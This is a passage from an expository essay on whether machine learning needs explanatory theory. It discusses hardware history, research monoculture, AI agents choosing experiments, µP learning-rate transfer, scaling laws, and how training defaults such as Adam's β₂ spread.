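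The neglect of neural networks is a better test, because LeCun used it to argue that a demand for theory does harm. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes the neglect largely to hardware. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. But they had to train networks on ordinary processors, which spend much of their time moving data to and from memory and are badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Graphics processors (GPUs), made for video games, do many such multiplications at once, and researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s. A 2012 project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

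Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, give a similar account of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Its design was nearly identical to a network LeCun built in 1989. AlexNet's inventors enlarged that design from about 10,000 parameters to 60 million and trained it on GPUs with over a million labelled photographs. The field adopted neural networks within a year or so, even though AlexNet had no more of a convergence guarantee than its predecessor, so the missing guarantee can't have been the main obstacle to adoption.

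Prejudice probably still played a part. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks the stigma might have lasted many more years without a striking result on a test that everyone understood.

An older episode supports LeCun better. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the perceptron, an early neural network, could not solve certain simple problems. Networks with an extra layer do not have this limitation, but the proof discouraged people from studying them too, and work on neural networks dwindled. The simple theorems that Rahimi wanted could have the same effect.

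Koch and Peterson's account also supports Rahimi in one respect. They write that neural networks lost popularity around 2000 largely because they were hard to train. Acceptable results took several attempts and a good deal of "art-like fiddling". If so, folklore was partly responsible for the delay, since better explanations of how to train networks might have kept more people working on them.

### Why rival approaches faded

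Koch and Peterson provide the most direct evidence on how the field chooses what to work on. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers, executives and government officials, and studied documents going back to the 1950s. They also analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues.

The early history of AI is evidence against the idea that more theory means faster progress. From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI researchers had many theories of intelligence, and the American defence research agency DARPA gave the leading groups large grants with few conditions. But the groups could not agree on what a good theory should achieve, so none could prove the others wrong, and funding collapsed in the late 1980s. DARPA then began to pay for narrowly defined tasks, such as translation, with a numerical score for success. Koch and Peterson conclude that the most dramatic progress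 came after this change and "largely because" of it. Still, the early theories were not the kind of rationale that Rahimi found missing. They concerned how minds work, and researchers seldom tested them on more than toy problems.

Koch and Peterson searched the papers for five competing approaches to AI and estimated how many papers on each appeared over time. The number of deep learning papers rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed flat. Because the field was growing exponentially, the other approaches' share of it shrank. They call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. In their view, researchers who have to beat the best published score find it safest to make a small change to the current best method. Large companies have similar reasons to prefer a bigger version of something that works.

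*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a study of the same history, connects this narrowing to the lack of explanations. Because deep networks are opaque, researchers found it harder to judge a method by anything except its score, which left little evidence in favor of a promising idea with a low initial score. This mechanism is plausible, but counts of papers can't test it, because the other approaches would also have faded if they had worked less well on the tasks people cared about. The counts also treat deep learning as one approach, so they miss any variety within it. Koch and Peterson consider it impossible to answer whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge.

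A good idea may also lose because of what Hooker calls the "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins if it happens to suit the available computers. Capsule networks, for example, were designed to fix weaknesses in how convolutional networks handle rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the lottery also speeds up the ideas it favours, as it did for deep learning.

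Hooker's essay is a historical review with no measurements, and she acknowledges that it is hard to find out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The essay does suggest one use for explanations. A poor score alone doesn't show whether the idea is bad or the hardware is unsuitable, but someone who knows why the method should work can test it on a small problem where speed doesn't matter.

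### Do large fields slow down?

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. They expected new ideas to have more trouble gaining attention in larger fields, because readers who face so many papers rely on familiar ones to make sense of the rest, and because many new ideas compete at once.

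Their results fit this prediction. In their analysis, a paper is disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it builds on.

| Papers published in a field per year | New papers that are disruptive | New papers among the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

The list of most-cited papers also changes less in larger fields. The year-to-year correlation between the rankings of the top 50 papers is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

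Age could explain part of this, since old fields tend to be large and may have settled on their best ideas. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each field with itself over time and controlled for the calendar year. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The uncorrected figures imply a rise of about 0.25 for the same increase, so most of that rise seems to come from something other than size. Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes.

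AI is one of the ten largest fields plotted in the study, but the study is little evidence about the effect of missing explanations, because mathematics is also among the ten and mathematicians prove their results. A stable list of highly cited papers may not even be a bad sign in machine learning. Researchers have cited the paper that introduced Adam thousands of times because they used Adam, and they would keep citing it however many new ideas appeared.

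### The bitter lesson

The strongest argument that the field can do without explanations comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers had made the same mistake for 70 years. They built their own knowledge of a task into their programs, which was satisfying and helped for a while, but general methods that used more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually did better. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of people who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Speech recognition, computer vision and Go followed a similar course.

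Later results have supported this argument. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins so well that researchers considered the task solved, although it left them no closer to understanding how proteins fold. The benchmarks that the field uses to measure progress also lacked a justification. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt writes that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." He notes that statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, while machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet for anyone to use repeatedly.

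But Sutton's lesson is about knowledge of chess or speech, while Rahimi was asking for knowledge of training. Someone who accepts the lesson still has to choose a learning rate for a larger network. Scaling up also depends on empirical knowledge. Before an expensive run, developers estimate the final loss with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs. Nobody fully understands why these formulas hold, but people have measured where they do, so they are tested rules of thumb rather than folklore.

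Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version of the argument that does apply to explanations of training. Improving a system used to require a better algorithm, and therefore some understanding. Now extra data and computing power bring fairly predictable improvements, while a search for explanations may find nothing. A company with a limited budget can reasonably choose the predictable option. An Apple scientist interviewed by Koch and Peterson called this option "the path of least resistance".

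François Chollet said in an interview that the field would have to explore new directions once this approach stopped producing progress. He roughly estimated that training runs had become 100 times as expensive for models that were perhaps twice as good. Models have continued to improve rapidly since then, but nobody knows how fast they would have improved with better explanations.

### Two proposals from 2026

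Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, separates three kinds of rigor. Conceptual rigor means using clear terms, epistemic rigor establishing how and why things work, and operational rigor making sure that a system performs well in practice. Operational rigor builds on a theory of flight in aircraft design, but he argues that it substitutes for theory in AI. Developers measure performance, change the system to raise the score, and measure again. Machine learning researchers can usually rerun an experiment as often as their budget allows, while doctors cannot experiment on patients so freely.

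According to Nguyen, this works much less well for safety. A test can show that a system did what its designers wanted in the cases they tried, but to be confident that it will avoid catastrophic harm in new situations, they need to understand when and why it might fail. On this account, missing explanations do little to slow the rise in scores but make it harder to build dependable systems.

Nguyen also reads history differently from LeCun, writing that reliable technology in the traditional sciences typically emerges from theoretical understanding. Both views can be true if engineers often build the first working device without a theory but need one to make later versions reliable. Galileo's telescope, which worked but produced coloured fringes, fits that pattern.

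In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez of York University in Canada argues that in most papers, researchers either pursue high scores without explaining them or prove theorems about networks too simple to resemble real ones. He wants researchers to start with an idea about why something happens, derive a "signature" (a pattern that should appear in real networks if the idea is right), and design an experiment to look for it.

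One of his examples is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two training examples. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label with the same proportions. This is meant to make the network behave almost linearly between examples. If it does, the network's scores for "cat" and "dog" should change in roughly a straight line as one picture gradually turns into the other. A researcher can check this on a small network, without beating any record. Diaz-Rodriguez expects such experiments to let people with modest budgets contribute more, which is close to what Rahimi hoped for.

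His longest example is hypothetical and shows how easily the procedure can go wrong. A theory of a single attention layer suggests that language models stick more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. To test this, the imagined researchers give three models prompts of 10 to 200 tokens and measure how similar the output is to the prompt. Their control is a simple recurrent network, which has no attention. The similarity rises with prompt length in the three models but not in the control, so they count the idea as supported.

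However, a longer prompt also contains more information about its topic, so any good language model should stay closer to that topic, with or without attention. The recurrent network may fail just because it writes badly, so a better control would be a model without attention that writes as well as the one with it. A signature is useful only if rival explanations predict something else. The random noise that Santurkar and colleagues added after batch normalization met that standard, because the covariate-shift account predicted that the noise would hurt training.

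Diaz-Rodriguez also discusses the objection that researchers may unconsciously adjust a targeted experiment until it confirms their story, whereas a public benchmark is harder to manipulate. He answers that clear predictions and controls can make targeted experiments equally rigorous. He tells those who regard machine learning as engineering that lasting progress in engineering also depends on understanding mechanisms. He does not measure how much faster a field would move under his proposal.

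### AI agents as experimenters

People have relied on folklore partly because experiments took up so much of their time. AI agents now design and run experiments with little human effort, which could make explanations less necessary. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well language models choose experiments, using eight new machine learning problems on subjects such as fine-tuning and selecting pretraining data. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding model runs it and reports the score, and the first model then chooses what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments. The best expert attempt at each problem served as the baseline.

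This baseline needed 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A result that took the expert 40 hours would therefore take the model about 17. An attempt cost $282 on average with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret so that future models can't train on them, but they did classify the recipes that the models found. They had another model search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four groups:

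- **Tuned:** a known recipe with adjusted settings
- **Composed:** a new combination of known parts
- **Modified:** a recipe with at least one known part whose structure had changed
- **Invented:** a recipe with at least one part that did not exist in the literature

Most of the less efficient attempts produced tuned recipes, and most of the better ones produced composed recipes. None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, with none invented. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for anyone to invent something comparable to batch normalization.

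#### Where cheap search is enough

When a problem has a clear score and experiments are short, an agent can search for good settings instead of copying them. That removes one of the main reasons for relying on folklore, and the search doesn't require an explanation of why the settings work.

The search is less helpful if its result has to apply to a model of a different size. In the AdamW experiments described earlier, the best learning rate for a model with 300 million parameters ruined training at 1.2 billion. Developers can afford only a few runs at the largest sizes, so they can't search there. They need a rule that predicts how the best settings change with size, and searching at one size can't provide it.

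A clear score also matters, and in real research the score is often unclear. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of the problems without telling the models how they would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never tried this version and might also have done worse on it.

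Choosing which problem to work on is even harder to score, and TasteVal does not cover it. Researchers at Anthropic have built a separate test, TASTE, in which models compare 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with answers supplied by experienced researchers. The test's designers estimate that other researchers would agree with those answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because experts often dispute the answers, an agent can't search very far using the score.

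#### More experiments, more lucky results

Making it easy to try many recipes can also create new folklore. If runs vary as much as in the earlier example of a lucky lead, the best of 1,000 equally good recipes will appear about 3.2 points better than average, compared with 1.9 for the best of 20. An agent that tries 1,000 recipes and reports the best one may therefore recommend a change that does nothing.

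A few more runs of the winner with new random seeds would expose most of these cases, but models often skip this check. In the attempts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

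#### Predicting the result first

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the earlier results. They measured the error relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and chance variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures.

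This means the models contain some information about what works, but it may be no easier to share than an experienced engineer's intuition. A correct prediction helps newcomers only if it comes with a reason they can understand and test. Otherwise they rely on a machine's tacit skill instead of a person's, and still lack the explanation Rahimi wanted from experts.

Another experiment suggests that thinking ahead can save computation. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 do much more reasoning between experiments. It often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run early. Its efficiency was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, at 53% higher cost. The confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. This version also searched the literature more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions.

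The same set-up could test Rahimi's claim more directly. Researchers could give every participant, human or AI, the same working recipe, and also give half of them a tested explanation of it. They could measure how much computation each group needed to improve the recipe. None of the studies of monoculture, field size or hardware made such a comparison.

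## Can theory replace trial and error?

Developers who tune a small model need a rule for adapting its settings to a larger model. The best-known rule is maximal update parametrization, or µP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived in 2021 from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. It is probably the clearest case in deep learning of a theory changing how people choose settings.

### Why wide networks need smaller steps

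A layer's width is the number of units in it. In a hidden layer of width n, each unit adds up n weighted inputs. Training starts from random weights, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. Programs normally compensate by giving the initial weights a typical size of 1/√n.

The changes from a training step do not cancel in this way. On a single example, the gradient for each weight is its input multiplied by a number shared by all the weights feeding the unit. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, in one direction if its input is positive and in the other if it is negative. Each of the n changes, multiplied by its input, therefore pushes the unit's output in the same direction. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, the output changes by about n times the learning rate.

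| Width | Learning rate | Change in one output |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.008 | 2.05 |
| 4,096 | 0.008 | 32.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.0005 | 2.05 |

A layer 16 times as wide therefore needs one sixteenth of the learning rate. *An Empirical Study of µP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) found this pattern in transformers that used a single learning rate for all their weights. As the width rose from 128 to 512 and then 2,048, the best rate fell from 1/64 to 1/256 and then 1/1,024. At the narrowest model's best rate, the widest model had a loss of 7.247, compared with 2.738 at its own best rate.

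Lowering the rate everywhere would also make a language model's embedding layer learn 16 times more slowly, for no benefit. This layer only looks up a stored list of numbers for each token, so it doesn't sum over the width. Under µP, the embedding layer in the example keeps its rate of 0.008, and only layers that sum over the width drop to 0.0005. µP also starts the output layer with smaller weights and scales down the scores that attention uses to compare tokens.

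Yang and Hu derived these rules by studying training as the network's width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues explain that any scaling that keeps training from exploding or stalling leads to one of two outcomes. In one, the network's internal features stay frozen and it behaves like a kernel machine, the older method that Rahimi and Recht worked on. In the other, which µP achieves, the features keep changing, as most tasks require.

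### Does the best learning rate carry over?

Working with OpenAI, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) turned the theory into a procedure called µTransfer in *Tensor Programs V*. A team sets up the large model according to µP, tunes a narrow version of it, and copies the settings to the large one. Microsoft's post *µTransfer* describes the benefit as less guessing about settings. The table gives three of the researchers' tests. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, so higher is better.

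| Task | Parameters, small and large model | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | 4 million, 40 million | 35.33 BLEU | 35.00 after tuning the large model directly with the same computation |
| BERT, an older language model | 13 million, 350 million | Loss of 1.683 | 1.731 with the standard settings |
| GPT-3 | 40 million, 6.7 billion | Loss of 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

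When the researchers copied settings without µP, training diverged in both the translation and BERT tests. For GPT-3, the whole search for settings took 7% as much compute as training the large model, and the resulting model performed comparably to one with 13 billion parameters.

Yang and colleagues found afterwards that the baseline in their GPT-3 comparison encoded word positions differently from the new model. They had also trained the new model with more precise arithmetic, because it kept diverging otherwise. Either difference may account for some of the gain.

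Lingle also noted that, although the copied settings worked well at 6.7 billion parameters, nobody had checked whether they were the best ones. Lingle therefore trained models with about 2 million, 40 million, 600 million and 10 billion parameters, each at three learning rates. The same base learning rate gave the lowest loss at all four sizes, though the largest model did almost as well at four times that rate, with a loss of 2.169 instead of 2.167. A finer search showed that the best rate shifted slightly as model size increased.

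Transfer also failed with any of three ordinary choices: trainable scaling factors in RMSNorm layers, the usual attention scaling, and the usual form of weight decay in AdamW. The first two problems were easy to fix, since removing the scaling factors and adopting µP's attention rule restored transfer and also lowered the loss.

### A useful rule with a doubtful explanation

The argument for µP assumes that weight changes line up with a layer's inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues measured this alignment in language models in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. Each of their updates averaged over about a million tokens, while the layers had at most about 6,000 inputs. For any one token, most of the update comes from other tokens, whose effects partly cancel. If these effects cancelled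 like random numbers, a layer 16 times as wide would change its output 4 times as much, rather than 16 times.

The weights also soon consist mainly of past updates, so they line up with the inputs about as well as new updates do. From then on, each step should change the weights by the same proportion in wide and narrow networks. µP's lower learning rate would make that proportion too small in wide networks.

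Keeping the product of the learning rate and weight decay constant corrects this. At each step, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to that product. Late in training, the proportional change in the weights per step depends on the product's square root. With a learning rate of 0.008 and a weight decay of 0.1, the product is 0.0008. Cutting only the learning rate to 0.0005 reduces the proportional change to a quarter. Also raising the weight decay to 1.6 keeps the product at 0.0008 and the proportional change the same. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well in long runs only when they adjusted weight decay in this way. The adjustment eventually cancels µP's correction.

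µP's remaining effect is to make steps smaller at the start of training, much like warmup. To test this, Kosson and colleagues dropped µP's learning-rate rule and added a warmup that began very low and rose exponentially. Transfer was again good, although the new warmup sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Simply lengthening the usual linear warmup did not work.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, looked for the part of µP that matters most. Their baseline used a learning rate proportional to 1/width in every layer and differed from µP in four ways. They tested all 16 combinations of these differences. Nearly all the benefit came from µP's higher learning rate in the embedding layer, and the baseline with only that change transferred about as well as µP. This doesn't contradict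 Kosson and colleagues, because Kalra and Barkeshli kept the 1/width rule for hidden layers throughout.

Like batch normalization, µP works for reasons that its inventors only partly identified. But µP's inventors had derived a specific number in advance, and it was close enough to be useful. Tuning a small model is worthwhile only if the best settings stop changing at a modest width while the loss keeps improving at larger widths. This happens in experiments, but Yang and colleagues pointed out that their theory did not explain why.

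### Beyond width

Developers rarely change only a model's width. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that µP transferred well to wider image classifiers but not to a much deeper one. The original µP theory covered only width, and researchers have since proposed two ways to extend it to depth, which lead to different solutions.

The best learning rate also depends on the length of training. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), it stayed the same across widths but fell roughly with the inverse cube root of the run's length, so a run eight times as long would need about half the rate. The convex theory of learning-rate schedules implies an inverse square root instead, which would cut the rate to about 35% of its original value.

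Keeping the best learning rate stable across model sizes doesn't guarantee a good model either. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) covers models of about 10 to 500 million parameters that learn from records of users' actions. The best rate varied across sizes by a factor of 2 with µP and a factor of 5 with the default set-up. But the default reached a much lower loss at every size, by about 0.7 to 0.9.

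An engineer can also fit a formula to many small runs without any theory of training. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters and obtained

learning rate = 38.5 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351)

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Doubling the parameters lowers the rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. The exponent for data is close to a third, which agrees with the cube-root rule.

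Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Models that used the fitted learning rate did clearly better on two general-knowledge tests than models that used an extended form of µP. Zhou and colleagues also found no benefit from a separate learning rate for embeddings, which conflicts with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. They kept the learning rate constant after warmup, so their comparison leaves out the final decay. A rate that is too high while constant may do better once it decays, so the ranking might change.

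Despite these limits, many developers use µP. Kosson and colleagues say that Falcon-H1 and Command A were trained with variants of it, and that Meta used a technique called MetaP for Llama 4. In an interview with Imbue, the company that funds his research, Jamie Simon said that developers used µP a lot "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and have since absorbed its ideas into how they scale up models. Outsiders can't easily check Simon's account because the leading companies publish few details.

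µP can also make experiments fairer. In *LpWM* (2026), researchers compared networks with widths from 384 to 4,096, and used µP so that a single learning rate would not favour some widths over others. For *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), researchers checked that the best rate carried over in each of the three architectures they compared. Such checks are still necessary because the theory doesn't automatically cover new designs. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), for example, concerns models that combine transformers with a type of recurrent network.

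### Batch size and learning rate

The linear scaling rule is a simpler case. An engineer who doubles the batch size also doubles the learning rate and takes half as many steps. Goyal and colleagues used it in the paper that introduced linear warmup.

Suppose a network takes four steps at a learning rate of 0.1, each with a batch of 256 examples. It moves by 0.1 times the sum of the four gradients. A single batch of 1,024 examples gives the average of those gradients, which is a quarter of their sum, so a rate of 0.4 produces the same movement. The two movements match only if the gradients barely change over the four small steps. Gradients change quickly at the start of training, which helps explain why Goyal and colleagues needed warmup.

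The rule also keeps the noise floor about the same. In the noisy quadratic described earlier, a rate of 0.01 gave a noise floor of 0.0025. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the noise variance to a quarter, and a rate of 0.04 then gives a floor of 0.0026.

For Adam, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues argued in 2022 that the learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size. If noise dominates the gradients, a batch four times as large halves their typical size. Adam divides by that size, so each step goes about twice as far in the useful direction. Doubling the learning rate then makes it about four times as far, to match the larger batch. Lingle used this rule with batches four times and one quarter the usual size, and µP still transferred the learning rate.

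These rules don't tell an engineer which batch size to choose. Larger batches need fewer steps but more computation in total. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a simple model of this trade-off in 2018:

(steps / fewest possible steps − 1) × (examples / fewest possible examples − 1) = 1

A team that accepts twice the minimum number of steps must process twice the minimum number of examples. If it accepts five times the minimum number of steps, it needs only 25% more examples than the minimum. The right choice depends on how the team weighs time against money.

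### Predicting loss without explaining it

The scaling laws that developers use before an expensive run have a simple form. Within one family of models, the loss falls along a curve as the number of parameters N increases:

loss = floor + A / N^α

Here A and α are fitted constants. Similar curves describe the effects of more data and more computation.

The exponent α determines how much larger a model must be to reduce the loss by a given amount. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes a model about 1,000 times as large if α is 0.1, but only 32 times as large if α is 0.2. Researchers have tried to explain the exponents by the structure of the data, such as the uneven frequency of the skills a model has to learn, but the architecture and optimizer may also affect them. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings before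 anyone trains a model.

Some researchers compare scaling laws to laws of physics that people found by measurement and explained later, such as Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it enters glass. A lens designer can use Snell's law without knowing why it holds. The comparison is encouraging, but glass bends light the same way every time, while a new mixture of training data may change a scaling law's exponent, which developers then have to measure again.

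### The case for a theory of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a theory they call "learning mechanics". It would describe how training moves a network's weights, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. They offer five lines of evidence:

- **Solvable models.** Researchers can calculate the whole course of training for some simple networks, including the two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues analysed.
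- **Limits.** Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity.
- **Empirical laws.** A few overall quantities, such as loss and sharpness, follow simple patterns.
- **Hyperparameters.** Rules such as µP separate the effects of settings that engineers used to tune together.
- **Universal behaviour.** Different networks often learn similar things. For example, two kinds of image generator produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise.

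The work on hyperparameters is the strongest evidence that theory can be useful, because it has changed what engineers do. Universal behaviour is weaker evidence, because it suggests that a simple explanation may exist but doesn't provide one. How similar two networks appear also depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Learning mechanics would meet Rahimi's demand for explanations that could turn out false. Simon and colleagues want it to make numerical predictions and have stated limits. One of their central ideas is that real networks roughly approximate infinitely large ones, so finite size saves computation but generally makes the results worse. They say this idea would be refuted by evidence that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

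They acknowledge that theory plays little role in daily practice and that training large models "remains more alchemy than science", citing Rahimi's 2017 talk. The wide use of µP is consistent with this, because µP is a rule for adjusting the learning rate, which is only one of the many questions that come up in building a model.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that many of the phenomena that need explaining appeared only recently, with large networks, that far more researchers now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. These are good reasons not to read too much into past failures, but they don't show that the search will succeed. Partial successes such as µP answer the objection better.

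Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far too simple for us to learn much about language models from them. Simon and colleagues accept that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but argue that "local" theories of single parts are already useful. The linear scaling rule and µP support this argument. But the work on µP also shows that a theory can give a good rule for large models even when its assumptions fail for most of their training. Engineers then can't use the theory to predict when the rule will stop working.

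Some critics say a theory of weights is too detailed to capture the high-level behaviour that matters, such as a model's abilities and goals. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning needs several levels of study. They compare learning mechanics to physics, research on the internal workings of trained models to biology, and research on behaviour to psychology. The division is reasonable, but it leaves open whether anyone can connect the levels. Simon and colleagues also agree with critics who want a theory of data, and think both theories are necessary.

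The newest objection is that AI systems will explain deep learning before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. The second reply is a guess, and it has become less convincing now that AI agents choose some machine learning experiments more efficiently than experts do. The third is stronger because people would need to understand the theory no matter who discovered it, but it isn't a reason for people to do all the work of discovering it.

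In the Imbue interview, Simon said that theory and trial and error already work together. Large AI companies have teams that measure how the best value of each setting changes with the others. When they find a clear pattern, such as an exponent close to 2, a theorist can often explain it. In this account, theory comes after the experiments and makes their results easier to extend, which is close to LeCun's view of how engineering and theory relate.

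### Which layers exist?

Parts of the layered stack of theories that Rahimi wanted in 2018 now exist.

| Level | What it can predict | How it follows from more detailed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training rule | Every weight after every step, but only by running the training | It is the starting point |
| Smooth approximations of training | The path of the weights, and how to change the learning rate with batch size | Derived most fully for training on the whole dataset at once, less so for Adam with small batches |
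| Very wide networks | How to change the learning rate with width | Derived, but some assumptions fail in long runs |
| Scaling laws | The final loss of a larger model | Measured, with no accepted derivation |

Engineers can use the lower two rows of the table much as a lens designer uses ray optics. The links between the rows are weaker than those between theories in optics, because nobody can derive the scaling laws from the other rows, and when a law fails, a user can't turn to a more basic theory to find out why.

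There is still no theory of the kind Rahimi most wanted, one that explains what each layer in a large network is for, as optics does for each element of a lens. Researchers who study the inner workings of trained models have found parts with recognizable functions, but they have no agreed mathematical definition of a "feature", the basic unit in many of their explanations. The engineers in Rahimi's essay could now calculate a new learning rate before making their network wider, but they would still have to retrain it to find out what happens when they remove a layer.

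## How is knowledge of training methods passed on?

An engineer who can't calculate what a network will do without one of its layers usually looks for someone who has already tried removing it. The answer may be in a paper's appendix, public code, a blog post or a colleague's memory. The engineer never looks up most settings, because the software library supplies default values. Settings are easy to copy, but the reasons for them often get lost. The machine learning researcher Mikio Braun (2022) complained that a typical paper contains many design decisions but no analysis of which ones made the biggest difference.

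### One Adam setting from 2014 to today

The usual value of Adam's β₂, which controls how quickly the optimizer discounts old squared gradients, spread from a paper to software libraries. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 and recommended 0.999 as a good default for the problems they had tested, such as recognizing handwritten digits and classifying small photographs. PyTorch and Keras, two popular libraries, use 0.999 as the default for every problem, so a beginner who specifies only a learning rate gets this value without ever seeing it.

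People who train language models mostly took their value for β2, a setting of the Adam optimizer, from papers that came after the original Adam paper. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, used 0.98, and OpenAI used 0.95 for GPT-3 in 2020. Neither paper gave a reason. Meta then used 0.95 for its OPT and LLaMA models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also used it in nanoGPT, a short public program that many people study to learn how language models work. A student may therefore train with 0.999 or 0.95, depending on whether they start from a library's default or from someone else's code.

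| Where the value appears | β₂ | Steps until half of the running average is new |
|---|---|---|
| Adam paper, PyTorch, Keras | 0.999 | about 693 |
| First transformer | 0.98 | about 34 |
| GPT-3, OPT, LLaMA, nanoGPT | 0.95 | about 14 |

A plausible reason for the lower value is that it should protect a long run from sudden changes in the data. Suppose β₁ is the usual 0.9, and a parameter's gradient has been steady at 1 and suddenly becomes 10. After ten steps at the new size, Adam's updates are 4.9 times as large as before if β₂ is 0.999, but only 1.1 times as large if it is 0.95, because the shorter average of squared gradients adjusts faster. However, values above 0.95 did better in both of the optimizer benchmarks described earlier.

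Learning rates spread in the same way, like the one that optimizer papers copied from GPT-3. In 2016 Karpathy joked on Twitter that 0.0003 was the best learning rate for Adam, and then had to explain that it was a joke. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), he seriously recommended the same rate, but only for a project's first baselines. His reason was that Adam tolerates a poor learning rate better than other optimizers do. University lecturers have since quoted the advice on their slides. A student who kept this rate for a small language model would be using less than a tenth of the rate that Wen and colleagues found best.

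### What laser builders could not learn from papers

Some know-how never appears in papers. In a 1974 study, the British sociologist Harry Collins examined how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser developed by a Canadian defence laboratory. He found no one who had succeeded using written information alone. The successful builders had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some teams failed even with such contact. The successful builders had picked up tacit knowledge, which people can use without being able to state it fully.

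Collins later distinguished several reasons why knowledge stays out of papers. Researchers may hide something. A visitor may not know what to ask, and the host may not realize what needs explaining. Some things are easier to show than to describe. Sometimes neither person knows that a detail matters. For example, one wire in the laser had to be short, and early builders who copied a working device could get this right without knowing that the length was important.

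Machine learning has similar cases. The inventors of the Sophia optimizer had no reason to mention their program's incomplete shuffling in their paper, because they didn't know it affected their choice of learning rate.

Unlike someone building a copy of a laser, anyone who copies a program also copies the details that nobody knows are important, so they can repeat a training run without ever meeting its authors. Contact matters more when they rebuild the method or want to change it. Raff succeeded much more often with papers whose authors replied to him, which is consistent with this.

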